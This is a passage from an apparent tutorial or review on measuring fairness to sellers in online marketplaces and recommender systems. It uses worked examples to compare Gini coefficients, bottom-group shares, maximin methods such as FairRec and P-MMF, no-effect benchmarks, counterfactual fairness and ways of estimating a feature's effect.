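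The definitions disagree only in Market D, where the platform's ranking reverses the order of the sellers. When sellers are ranked by sales, the bottom third is sellers 5 and 6, who have the same 16.7% share that sellers 1 and 2 had in Market A. When they are ranked by appeal, the bottom third is still sellers 1 and 2, whose share is triple what it was in Market A.

Re-ranking sellers after each policy therefore compares different people and can reverse the conclusion. Suppose another ranking gives sellers 1 and 2 sales of 3.5 each, leaves sellers 3 and 4 at 2, and cuts sellers 5 and 6 to 0.5. The bottom third's share falls from 16.7% to 8.3% if the group is chosen by sales, but rises to 58.3% if it is chosen by prior appeal. Choosing by sales shows how badly the sellers with the lowest sales do, whoever they are, while choosing by prior appeal shows what happened to the sellers who started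 out weakest.

If the bottom group is defined by a prior ranking, such as last month's sales, it will include sellers who were merely unlucky, and their share will tend to recover this month whatever the platform does. Data cleaning can also move providers out of the bottom group. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li et al.) divides providers into thirds by catalogue size. It merges 614 small breweries into one artificial provider, which has thousands of beers and therefore falls in the large-catalogue group.

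### What the share leaves out

The bottom-group share does not depend on how sales are spread within the group. If seller 1 in Market A loses its only sale to seller 2, the bottom third still has 16.7% of sales, although one of its two members now sells nothing. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.222 to 0.250.

The bottom group's share also doesn't depend on how sales are divided among the sellers above the cutoff. If sellers 3, 4 and 5 drop to one sale each and seller 6 makes seven, the bottom third still has two of the 12 sales, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.417. With six sellers, a bottom-third share of 16.7% is compatible with any Gini coefficient from 0.167 to 0.417.

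The choice of cutoff is arbitrary and can decide which market looks fairer. Of Markets E and F from the previous section, Market F looks fairer by the bottom third's share, and the bottom half's share is the same in both. Market E looks fairer by the share of the bottom two-thirds, which is 55.6% of sales there and 44.4% in Market F. Reporting shares at several cutoffs, or the whole Lorenz curve, avoids the problem.

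Inactive accounts can make the measure useless. If six sellers with no sales join Market A, the bottom third then consists of four sellers with no sales, and its share is zero. On freelancing platforms, where an estimated 88% of registered profiles have never obtained work, even the bottom 80% of all profiles has a share of zero.

### When the group has few sales

Ranking sellers by outcome puts unlucky ones at the bottom, so the bottom group's share is too low even when all sellers are identical. In a large pool of identical sellers whose sales are independent and random, the bottom third should have 33.3% of sales on merit. It gets about 30% when sellers average 100 sales each, 22% when they average ten and 18% when they average five. When they average one sale, the bottom third gets nothing, because 37% of sellers sell nothing.

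If the analyst fixes the group in advance, its measured share doesn't have this bias, but it still varies by chance. If a group's true share is *s* and the market makes *N* independent sales, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*). With 60 sales, the standard error for the two weakest sellers in Market A is 4.8 percentage points. Their measured share could easily be anywhere from 7% to 26%, a range too wide to distinguish Market A from Market B. With 6,000 sales, the standard error is about half a point.

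Analysts sometimes remove sparse data. In *Seller-side Outcome Fairness in Online Marketplaces*, Ye, Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues (2023) dropped every brand with fewer than 10,000 item views from a public dataset of electronics sales to make their simulation more stable. Dropping these brands is reasonable for estimating how often buyers purchase, but a bottom-group share computed from the remaining brands would leave out most of the brands it is meant to describe.

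### Groups of different sizes

The bottom third always contains a third of the sellers, but a group such as women or new sellers can make up any fraction of them. A market share of 25% is low for a group that makes up half the sellers and high for one that makes up a tenth, so the analyst has to divide the group's market share by its share of the sellers.

Suppose sellers 1 and 3 in Market A are women and the others are men. The women make 3 of the 12 sales, or 25%, and are a third of the sellers, so the ratio of their market share to their share of sellers is 0.25/0.333 = 0.75. Dividing their average sales, 1.5, by the market average, 2, gives the same result. Li and colleagues use this ratio to calculate how much inequality there is between groups.

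A ratio of 1 means parity. The Kiva study examines gender as well as a bottom third. A group defined by gender can score above 1, unlike a bottom group ranked by outcome, because its members are not selected for selling the least.

Comparing the two groups directly gives a different figure from comparing one group with the overall average. In the example, the men average 2.25 sales, so the women's average of 1.5 is 67% of the men's but 75% of the overall average. The gap between the two percentages grows with the group's size, since a larger group brings the overall average closer to its own. Analysts should state which comparison they use.

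Unless a group's market share is divided by its share of sellers, a change in membership can look like progress. If women's market share rises from 20% to 30% while their share of sellers rises from 20% to 40%, the ratio of market share to seller share falls from 1 to 0.75. This means the average woman has gone from the market average to 25% below it.

### Why give priority to the worst off

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for judging an arrangement by its effect on the worst off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, since they might end up in it. Economists call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum.

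The economist John Harsanyi objected that people with an equal chance of every position would choose the highest average instead. Maximin can justify large losses for most sellers in exchange for a small gain for the worst off. Suppose a policy raises sellers 1 and 2 in Market A from 1 sale each to 1.1 but cuts sellers 3 and 4 to 1.1 and sellers 5 and 6 to 1.5. The policy is better under maximin, even though 38% of all sales disappear. A more moderate view, prioritarianism, gives gains for the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority. The average of the bottom group is another compromise, ranging from the worst seller's outcome when *α* is tiny to the market average when *α* = 1.

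Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, and the weakest seller on one website may be a prosperous company elsewhere. In *P-MMF*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023) give a practical argument for maximin in recommendation, which is that weak providers make up most of a platform and will leave if they get no support. Biswas and colleagues compare a guaranteed minimum of exposure to a minimum wage, which sets a floor without making everyone's income equal.

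### Guaranteeing a minimum of exposure

If *m* customers each see *k* recommendations, there are *mk* places to share among *n* producers. The most places a platform can guarantee every producer is *mk*/*n*, rounded down. Biswas and colleagues' method, FairRec, lets the platform guarantee all or part of this number.

FairRec first creates that many copies of each producer. Customers then take turns, and each receives the most relevant producer still available that isn't already on their list. When the copies run out, the method fills each customer's remaining places with the most relevant producers, without limiting how often a producer can appear across lists.

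Suppose three buyers each see three of six sellers, and all rank them from seller 6 (best) down to seller 1. An ordinary recommender shows everyone sellers 4, 5 and 6, so the bottom third gets no exposure and the Gini is 0.5. The three lists have nine places in total, so FairRec can guarantee each seller one appearance. After two rounds, every seller has appeared once. Two of the three remaining places go to seller 6 and one goes to seller 5. The bottom third now has two of the nine places, or 22.2%, and the Gini is 0.241.

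The first stage can end early if a customer's list already includes every producer that still has copies left. Biswas and colleagues proved that every producer still appears at least once and that at least *n* − *k* producers get the full guarantee. For the New York businesses, with 20 places per customer, at least 835 of the 855 businesses get the guaranteed 261 appearances. In the simulations, almost all producers reached the guaranteed minimum, while producers lost on average up to 20% of their original exposure.

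FairRec counts every place on a list equally. Under the position weights described earlier, 261 appearances in 20th place carry only as much weight as about 59 in first place, so a platform could meet the guarantee with places that few people look at.

### Raising the lowest provider

Xu and colleagues' method, P-MMF, has no fixed minimum. It re-ranks recommendations to maximise

average relevance to users + *λ* × minₚ(*e*ₚ/*γ*ₚ),

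where *e*ₚ is the number of times provider *p* appears, *γ*ₚ is the provider's weight and *λ* sets the importance of fairness. The system assigns each provider a penalty and subtracts it from the relevance scores of that provider's items. As users arrive, penalties rise for providers who have had a lot of exposure and fall for those who have had little.

In a small test with 10 providers, Xu and colleagues compared the maximin objective with one that adds up the logarithms of providers' exposure, which also favours weak providers but less strongly. At three settings of *λ*, the maximin objective raised the exposure of the least-exposed 60% of providers by 19%, 19% and 13%, while the logarithmic objective raised it by 10%, 16% and 10%.

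In the full-size tests, weights were proportional to the number of items a provider offered, so a brand with 50 items needed ten times as much exposure as one with five to count as equally well off. The weights also capped each provider's exposure. In data from the review site Yelp, where the 23 "providers" were cities, no city could exceed its proportional share by more than about 4%. Some of the equality in these tests may therefore come from the caps rather than from maximin.

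Li and colleagues compared FairRec and P-MMF in November 2026, choosing settings that kept accuracy near 90% of the original recommender's. On beer reviews, with one of two underlying recommenders, FairRec lowered the Gini coefficient of breweries' exposure from 0.972 to 0.807, and P-MMF lowered it to 0.908. An index especially sensitive to low exposure fell from 19.3 to 1.4 with FairRec but only to 11.7 with P-MMF. Given the tiny constant that Li and colleagues add to zeros, these values imply that roughly 70% of breweries had no exposure under the original recommender, at most 5% under FairRec and roughly 40% under P-MMF. However, P-MMF did better on an index sensitive to concentration at the top, with 8.0 against FairRec's 13.1. On video games, P-MMF had a much lower Gini than FairRec, 0.378 against 0.741.

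FOCF, another method in the comparison, improved the Gini on the video-game data from 0.918 to 0.894 but worsened the bottom-sensitive index from 9.5 to 13.2. By the same calculation, the fraction of brands with no exposure grew from about a third to nearly half.

Ye and colleagues, most of whom work at Walmart, rejected maximin because the worst seller on a marketplace typically earns nothing, which leaves the minimum at zero and offers little guidance. They instead rewarded the system for each seller's clicks up to a target of five. About 80% of sellers were below that target. In simulations on marketplace data, the number of sellers above the target rose by 11% with a small reward, and revenue rose by 0.13%. With a larger reward, the number rose by 28% and revenue fell by 0.84%.

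Exposure may also fail to bring in any business. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fake exposure" for an app's recommendations of places that users can't reach. If an app starts giving 30% of its recommendations to a museum too remote for any user to visit, the museum's share of exposure rises from 0 to 30% but its share of visits stays at 0. Outside marketplaces, *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) reports a related problem in which policies that optimised a maximin objective could score poorly on separate fairness metrics, especially at intermediate levels of capacity.

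### Does helping the worst off lower the Gini?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics*, proved a link between the worst-off group and the Gini. They were studying groups of users, but the mathematics applies equally to sellers. For *L* groups of equal size, their result simplifies to

*G* ≤ (1 − 1/*L*)(1 − *μ*₁/*μ*),

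where *μ*₁ is the worst group's average, *μ* is the overall average and *G* is the Gini across the group averages. The proof replaces every group below the top one with a copy of the worst group. This can only lower the Lorenz curve, so it gives the highest Gini possible for that minimum.

If the six sellers in Market A are treated as three pairs with averages of 1, 2 and 3, the bound is 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.333, and the actual Gini is 0.222. The bound falls if the worst pair's average rises while the overall average stays the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the worst group's average can be used as a proxy for fairness.

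But a lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a lower Gini. Suppose the three pairs' market shares change from 16.7%, 33.3% and 50% to 18%, 18% and 64%. The worst pair's share rises and the ceiling falls from 0.333 to 0.307, yet the Gini rises from 0.222 to 0.307 because the middle pair loses almost half its share, mostly to the top pair.

The Gini equals the bound in this case, although Wang and colleagues state that this happens only when all groups are equal. But their proof requires equality only among the groups below the top one. The two are also equal in Market C, where pairs average 2, 2 and 3 and both the Gini and the bound are 0.095.

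Even the bound can rise when the worst group gains, if the rest of the market gains faster. For example, if the pairs' averages go from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.5, 2 and 8.5, the worst pair sells 50% more, but the overall average doubles and the bound rises from 0.333 to 0.417. The bound uses only group averages, so it does not measure inequality inside a group.

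## The benchmark in which a feature has no effect

The Gini coefficient and the bottom group's market share show how unequal sales are, but not why. A no-effect benchmark helps explain the inequality by isolating the influence of one feature, such as a smile in the profile photo.

Athey and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind for photos on Kiva and call it "fair". A neutral name is safer, since a market can match the benchmark exactly and still be unfair in other ways.

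### From the feature to the benchmark

In Market B, the feature is a smile, which only sellers 5 and 6 have. The analyst next needs a model of how the feature affects buyers' choices. If seller *i* has appeal *a*ᵢ and a smile multiplies a seller's weight by *m*, the seller's market share is

*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*m*^(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*m*^(*f*ⱼ),

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if the seller smiles and 0 if not. In Market B, *m* is 2. Setting *m* to 1 removes the effect, and recomputing the formula for all six sellers gives the shares in Market A.

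The analyst has to recompute every share, including those of sellers who don't smile. In this model, the 16.7% of sales that sellers 5 and 6 lose goes to the other four sellers in proportion to their appeal. On a real site, some sellers are closer substitutes than others, so a buyer who no longer chooses one seller's walnut table may turn to the only other seller of walnut tables. The benchmark's accuracy therefore depends on how well the model predicts what buyers would do instead.

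### Distance from the benchmark

If *s*ᵢ* is a seller's share in the benchmark, the distance between the real market and the benchmark is

½ Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ*|.

Nobody smiles in Market D, so the feature to remove is the extra exposure that the ranking gives to weak sellers. Removing it also turns Market D into Market A, so Market A is the benchmark for Markets B, C and D. The table shows each seller's gap from that benchmark in percentage points.

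| Seller | Benchmark share | Market B | Market C | Market D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 8.3% | −2.8 | +6.0 | +16.7 |
| 3 and 4, each | 16.7% | −5.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 5 and 6, each | 25.0% | +8.3 | −3.6 | −16.7 |
| Distance | | 16.7 | 11.9 | 33.3 |

Halving the sum avoids counting each displaced sale twice, once for the seller who lost it and once for the seller who gained it. The distance is therefore the fraction of sales that would have to move to a different seller to turn the real market into the benchmark. This fraction is one in six in Market B, about one in eight in Market C and one in three in Market D.

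The individual gaps are worth publishing along with the total. In Market B, sellers 3 and 4 lose twice as many percentage points as sellers 1 and 2, but all four lose a third of their benchmark share. Adding up the gaps by group can also reveal a pattern that the total doesn't show. If sellers 1 to 4 are women, the smile lowers women's combined market share by 16.7 points, but if the women are sellers 1, 3 and 5, their combined share doesn't change, because seller 5's gain cancels the losses of sellers 1 and 3. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point with six imaginary job-recommendation systems. The systems score similarly when the analyst compares individual jobs and candidates, but very differently when the analyst compares groups.

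Biega and colleagues use the same sum without halving it, and acknowledge that it ignores how the unfairness is spread among individuals. For example, the halved sum is 6 whether seller 1 loses six points to seller 6 or sellers 1, 2 and 3 lose two points each to sellers 4, 5 and 6. Wu and colleagues square each gap before averaging, which makes the single large loss count three times as much as the three small ones together. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on the ratios between two distributions rather than the differences. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, and in one of the two orders it is infinite if a seller who should have had some sales has none. Apart from Market A itself, all of these formulas put Market C closest to the benchmark and Market D furthest from it.

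Chance alone increases the distance, just as it raises the Gini. Even if buyers chose exactly as the benchmark assumes, the distance would average about 11 points with 60 sales, almost as large as Market C's, and about one point with 6,000 sales.

### The three measures side by side

| Market | Gini | Bottom third by sales | Bottom third by prior appeal | Distance from benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
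| A | 0.222 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| B | 0.370 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 16.7 points |
| C | 0.095 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 11.9 points |
| D | 0.222 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3 points |

Market D has the same Gini coefficient as the benchmark but is further from it than any other market. Suppose a platform starts as Market B, wants to undo the effect of smiling, and checks its progress by comparing Gini coefficients. A ranking that turned Market B into Market D would look like a complete success because the Gini would fall from 0.370 to the benchmark's 0.222, but the market's distance from the benchmark would double.

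The share of the bottom third by prior appeal reveals the problem in Market D, but it can miss others. If a ranking swapped the weights of sellers 3 and 4 with those of sellers 5 and 6, the Gini would still be 0.222 and sellers 1 and 2 would still have 16.7% of sales, but the market would be 16.7 points from the benchmark, as far as Market B. An analyst who has a benchmark should therefore compare outcomes provider by provider and use the summary scores only as a supplement. Athey and colleagues compare their simulated policies with the benchmark by Gini and bottom-third share, which can mislead if a policy changes the order of the borrowers.

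Market C has the lowest Gini and the highest bottom-third share by sales, but it departs from the benchmark because the smile moves 11.9% of sales from sellers 3–6 to sellers 1 and 2. The distance from the benchmark doesn't depend on whether the feature helps weak sellers or strong ones. People who value equal sales for their own sake may welcome the shift, but those who think a photo shouldn't decide who earns money have the same objection to Market C as to Market B.

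### Three ways to remove a feature's effect

Setting *m* to 1 describes a market in which buyers no longer care about smiles. An analyst could also imagine that everyone smiles, or that smiling is unrelated to a seller's other qualities.

If everyone in the example smiles, the weights become 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6. Each is double its weight in Market A, so the shares are the same. This version is more useful because a platform can encourage sellers to smile but can't easily stop buyers from noticing smiles. Athey and colleagues define their benchmark as a market that style doesn't affect, then build it by giving every borrower the favoured kind of photo.

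Assigning smiles independently of type removes only the link between smiling and appeal. Suppose two of the six sellers smile, as in Markets B and C, but a lottery chooses which two. Over all 15 possible pairs, the average shares are close to the benchmark: 16.9% for sellers 1 and 2 together, 33.5% for sellers 3 and 4, and 49.6% for sellers 5 and 6. But any single draw still favours whoever smiles. Across these draws, the average distance from the benchmark is 16.0 points and the average Gini is 0.273. The link matters because, as Athey and colleagues explain, type and style are separate sources of inequality when they are unrelated, compound each other when strong sellers have the favoured style, and offset each other when weak sellers have it.

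The other two versions, in which smiles stop mattering or everyone smiles, give identical shares only under certain conditions. The comparison is also complicated by buyers who leave without buying. Suppose leaving has a weight of 12. If smiles don't matter, the sellers' combined weight is also 12, and half of all visitors buy something. If everyone smiles, the sellers' combined weight rises to 24, and two-thirds of visitors buy. Each seller's share of completed sales is the same in both cases, but each sells a third more when everyone smiles.

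An analyst who wants to study only how sales are divided can keep the fraction of visitors who buy at its actual level, as Athey and colleagues did. In Market B with the option to leave, 60% of visitors (18/30) buy. If that 60% is divided according to the benchmark, seller 1 sells to 5% of visitors, compared with 3.3% in reality. Keeping the fraction fixed matters because a smile can bring in new customers as well as take them from rivals. Compared with a market in which smiles don't matter, sellers 5 and 6 together sell to an additional 15% of visitors in Market B. Two-thirds of these sales are new, and one-third would have gone to sellers 1 to 4.

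Differences in buyers' tastes can then affect the shares themselves. Suppose half of all visitors are interested only in sellers 1 to 4 (the first group) and the other half only in sellers 5 and 6 (the second group). Leaving has a weight of 6 for everyone, and only the second group responds to smiles. If smiles don't matter, half of each group buys, and the market shares are those of Market A. If everyone smiles, half of the first group still buys, but two-thirds of the second group does, so the share of sellers 5 and 6 rises from 50% to 57.1%. Without the option to leave, the difference in tastes would not affect the shares, because each buyer would compare only sellers who all smile.

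The two versions also differ if smiling helps some sellers more than others. If smiling tripled the weights of sellers 1 and 2 but doubled everyone else's, sellers 1 and 2 would each have a share of 11.5% instead of 8.3% in a market where everyone smiles. Athey and colleagues cite a study of Airbnb in which smiling in the profile photo increased bookings by about 3.5% on average but by more than 8% for male hosts.

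### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) apply a similar idea to decisions about individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. For someone with attribute *a*, such as a particular race, and other known characteristics *x*, the requirement is

P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

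for every prediction *y* and every other value *a*′ that the attribute could take. Here *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the prediction that the same person would have received with attribute *a*′.

The analyst first infers hidden background factors from what is known about the person, then changes the attribute in a causal model, and finally recomputes everything the attribute influences while holding the background factors fixed.

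Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that wants to predict car accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour will overcharge them, even if it never uses race. If a driver's preference for red equals aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that race, an insurer that knows the driver's race can subtract the 1 to recover aggressiveness, which race doesn't affect. Ignoring an attribute therefore doesn't remove its effect. Similarly, a platform that deletes photos from its ranking data but still learns from clicks will keep favouring people who smile in their photos, because smiles attract clicks.

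Counterfactual fairness also distinguishes two markets that are equivalent under the no-effect benchmark. If smiles don't matter to buyers, seller 1 has 8.3% of sales with or without one. If buyers do care but every seller smiles, seller 1 also has 8.3%, but would drop to 1/23, or 4.3%, by not smiling. Only the first market is counterfactually fair with respect to smiling.

Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity, the simpler requirement that groups have the same distribution of outcomes. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*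 (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent.

Parity alone isn't enough. A bank that approves the strongest half of male applicants and the weakest half of female applicants satisfies parity, but it rejects strong women whom it would have approved if they were men. Rosenblatt and Witter propose requiring an algorithm to preserve the order of individuals within each group, which would rule out this bank's policy.

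Counterfactual fairness also doesn't always imply parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that it does in a model of university admissions, but only without confounding, which means hidden common causes. Confounding is likely with a feature such as smiling. Suppose successful sellers hire photographers, who tell them to smile. Parity between smilers and non-smilers then fails even if buyers don't care about smiles, because the two sellers who smile in Market A average 25% of sales and the others 12.5%.

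### Comparing providers who are otherwise alike

Basu and colleagues describe many fairness definitions as a form of conditional independence. Among people who are alike in some chosen respect, the distribution of what they receive should be the same in every group. In the example market, sellers with the same appeal should have the same distribution of sales whether or not they smile.

This test would detect the smile's effect if only seller 5 smiled, because seller 5 would have 40% of sales and seller 6 would have 20%, despite their equal appeal. But in Market B both sellers with an appeal of 3 smile, so there is no unsmiling seller of equal appeal to compare them with. The condition isn't violated, even though the smile has raised their share by a third. The no-effect benchmark instead uses a model to predict what sellers 5 and 6 would have sold without the smile's effect. That prediction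 depends on the model and can't be checked against similar sellers in the same market.

The analyst must also choose which sellers count as "alike". If a smile increases sales by attracting clicks, comparing sellers with the same number of clicks will hide this effect. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that analysts should state such causal assumptions explicitly, because a fairness definition that conflicts with the real causes can lead to harmful decisions.

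### Targets based on merit

An analyst can also decide what share each provider ought to have without asking what causes the inequality. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, propose that each group's exposure should be proportional to its relevance. In their example, three male job applicants have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers find the applicant relevant. Ranking the six by score gives the men about 64% of the exposure, whereas making exposure proportional to relevance would give them 51%.

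Singh and Joachims also consider making clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance. This makes sense for groups, but for individuals it has the odd result that everyone must get equal exposure, because relevance already determines how many views turn into clicks. They note that this would mean ranking the applicants at random.

In the example market, a target proportional to appeal is the same as Market A, so it matches the no-effect benchmark. The two differ when the relevance scores are biased. If a platform estimated relevance from sales in Market B, it would conclude that sellers 5 and 6 deserve 33.3% each, and Market B would meet the target exactly. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the women's slightly lower scores could come from bias among 3% of employers, but they set that problem aside. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar problem with arrest records,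 which partly reflect where the police patrol.

Proportional targets also depend on the scale of the scores. If a site rated the six sellers 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 instead of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, the order and the gaps would stay the same, but seller 1's target would rise from 8.3% to 12.5% and seller 6's would fall from 25% to 20.8%.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) sets a merit-based target for each of seven AI systems, a "fair share" proportional to its score on 500 factual questions. Ten simulated users chose among the systems and updated their preferences according to whether the answers were correct. The highest-scoring system, Qwen3, had a fair share of 28.9%. When Qwen3 was available from the start and DeepSeek V3.2 joined halfway, Qwen3 received 57.8% of the questions in the second half. When Qwen3 joined halfway, it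 received 36.0%. By the distance formula above, the final shares were 28.9 points from the targets in the first case and 16.1 in the second, although the systems and targets were the same.

With only ten users, the exact figures are weak evidence. The largest gap also has a good reason, since a user who learns that one system is the most accurate should use it every time, not in proportion to its score. This objection to proportional shares applies to any marketplace where buyers can recognise the best option. A no-effect benchmark avoids it by deriving the shares from a model of buyers' choices.

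### Targets based on need

*Equity vs. Equality* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead bases targets on what each provider wants. New brands may care most about being seen, and established ones about sales. The platform assigns each provider a value for a view and a value for a sale, adds up the provider's gain, and divides it by the gain the provider expects. The market is fair if this ratio is the same for every provider.

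Suppose two brands each get 1,000 views and 20 sales. The established brand gains nothing from a view and 10 from a sale, for a total of 200. The new brand gains 0.2 from a view and 5 from a sale, for a total of 300. If both expect 300, the established brand has received only two-thirds of that, so the platform should shift some exposure towards it even though both brands got the same number of views and sales. Tu and colleagues' formula becomes the merit-based rule, under which exposure has to be proportional to relevance, if every view is worth 1, sales are worth nothing and a provider's expected gain equals its average relevance.

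Finding out what providers need is difficult. Tu and colleagues suggest using prices, production costs or the fee a provider would pay for exposure. But providers have a reason to exaggerate their needs if their answers affect their ranking, and the fee they would pay depends partly on how much money they have.

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of distance formula. If all six sellers had the same needs and valued only sales, each should have 16.7% of sales. Market C would be closest to that target, at 9.5 points, followed by Markets A and D at 16.7 points and Market B at 33.3. Market D would be as fair as Market A, even though it is furthest from the no-effect benchmark.

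### When the feature says something about quality

One objection to the no-effect benchmark is that buyers may have good reasons to care about the feature. A photo of a tidy workshop might be a sign of careful work. Removing its effect would then treat a sensible preference as a bias and move sales towards worse sellers.

The analyst can check whether the feature predicts quality. On Kiva, style features in photos didn't improve predictions of whether borrowers would repay, which suggests that lenders who want their money back have no reason to use them. But lenders might care about more than repayment. Athey and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that photos might also indicate how much good a loan would do, and that they had no suitable measure of this.

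If a feature carries some information about quality, the analyst can remove only the excess effect. Suppose a smile doubles a seller's weight, but smiling sellers are only 20% better. Setting *m* to 1.2 instead of 1 gives sellers 5 and 6 a benchmark share of 27.3% each, and Market B's distance falls from 16.7 points to 12.1. The main difficulty is agreeing on how much better smiling sellers are.

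### Biases that remain

Removing the effect of one feature leaves every other bias in place. Market D's ranking is reversed, but its distance from a benchmark that removes only the effect of smiling is zero. The appeal scores could also include prejudice. If buyers avoid sellers 1 and 2 because of their race, Market A preserves that disadvantage. In the Kiva simulations, giving everyone the favoured kind of photo narrowed the gap between men and women but didn't close it.

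This is a reason to name the feature whenever reporting the distance, and to build benchmarks for several features. Analysts should remove the features both one at a time and together, because their effects don't simply add up. Suppose a smile and a high ranking each double the weights of sellers 5 and 6, giving them 80% of sales together. Removing either feature lowers this to 66.7%, a drop of 13.3 points. Removing both lowers it to 50%, a drop of 30 points, which is more than the 26.7 points from adding the two separate drops.

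No set of benchmarks can show that a market is free of bias, because an analyst can only remove the effects of features that someone has thought of and measured.

### Attributes that change everything else

A seller can smile in a new photo and leave the rest of the profile unchanged. But it isn't clear what "the same seller with a different gender" would mean, because a man who had grown up as a woman might have had a different trade, less access to credit and a smaller business.

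Kusner and colleagues let everything that the attribute causes change along with it, and hold the background factors fixed. This is consistent, but it requires a causal model of much of a person's life. They also mention path-specific versions, in which the analyst decides which of the attribute's effects a decision may take into account.

For a marketplace, it helps to separate buyers' reactions to an attribute from the attribute's other consequences. Suppose banks lent a woman less money because of her gender, so she has 10 listings and a man has 20 similar ones. If buyers are also 20% less likely to choose a listing when the seller is a woman, her share of their combined sales is 8/(8 + 20), or 28.6%. Without the buyers' reaction, her share would be 10/(10 + 20), or 33.3%. If the effect of the banks' lending were removed too, it would be 50%.

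A platform has more control over the first effect than the second, and researchers can measure the first by showing buyers profiles that differ only in the seller's apparent gender. The 33.3% figure is therefore easier to defend as an estimate, but using it means accepting the banks' lending decisions as part of the benchmark. Someone who believes the marketplace should compensate for those decisions would choose 50%.

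## How a feature's effect is estimated

In a real market, the feature is already there and buyers have reacted to it, so the analyst can't observe a no-effect benchmark and has to estimate what would have happened without the feature. The four main methods for doing this each depend on a different assumption.

| Method | What the analyst compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting existing data | Sellers with and without the feature, allowing for their other differences | The data include everything that affects both the feature and sales |
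| Varying one feature at random | Similar profiles with and without the feature | Nothing else changes, and one seller's version doesn't affect another's sales |
| Changing a separate market | Whole cities or groups of users | The markets are alike, and few people trade across them |
| Simulating from a choice model | Actual outcomes and the model's prediction without the feature | The model correctly predicts whom buyers would choose instead |

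### Separating a smile from a good seller

In Market B, the two smiling sellers average 6 units of sales and the other four average 1.5, a ratio of four to one. Smiling accounts for only a factor of two in that ratio, because it doubles the weight of sellers 5 and 6, who already have twice the average appeal of the others.

An analyst who knows how appealing each seller is to buyers can adjust for it when estimating a feature's effect. Real data instead contain prices, ratings and descriptions, which may leave out something that affects sales. If careful sellers both smile in their photos and answer messages quickly, and the data don't record response times, the analyst will attribute to smiling sales that resulted from quick replies.

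More data of this kind doesn't solve the problem. If sellers 5 and 6 always smile and the analyst doesn't know their appeal, Market B looks the same whether their appeal is 3 and a smile doubles it or their appeal is 6 and a smile does nothing. Economists say that such an effect is not identified.

Suppose seller 5 stops smiling in the photo for a week. The weights become 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and seller 5's share falls from 33.3% to 20%. The ratio of the two shares, 1.67, understates the smile's effect because the total weight has fallen too. Comparing seller 5 with seller 3, whose weight is constant, corrects for this. Seller 5 outsold seller 3 by three to one with the smile and by 1.5 to one without it, so the smile doubles seller 5's weight. But if seller 5 also raised prices that week, the comparison would mix the two effects. Random assignment avoids this, because a coin toss that decides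 who smiles is unrelated to prices, appeal or response times.

Choice models usually express a seller's weight as

exp(*β* × other features + *γ* × smile),

so a smile multiplies the weight by *m* = e^*γ*. If *γ* is 0.69, *m* is 2. The analyst picks the values that make the observed choices most likely, and setting *γ* to 0 then gives the benchmark. The model still needs good evidence about *γ*, from an experiment or from well-adjusted data. Its contribution is to turn an effect on individual choices into a prediction for the whole market.

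### The Music Lab experiment

The sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a market in which they could observe the benchmark. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they investigated why hit songs are so much more successful than average, yet so hard to predict. They suspected social influence, meaning that people choose songs partly because others have chosen them.

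Salganik and Watts explain the reasoning with Harry Potter in a later article, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009). Eight publishers rejected the first book. A fan could say it succeeded because it was what people wanted, and a sceptic could say it was lucky. To settle the argument, someone would have to rerun history several times from the publication date.

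The Music Lab website did this on a small scale, with 14,341 participants in two successive experiments and 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors, mostly American teenagers, could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free. To check that the music was unfamiliar, Salganik and colleagues asked participants whether they had heard of three other bands from the same pool and one that didn't exist. About 14% said they had heard of the invented band, a higher share than for two of the three real bands.

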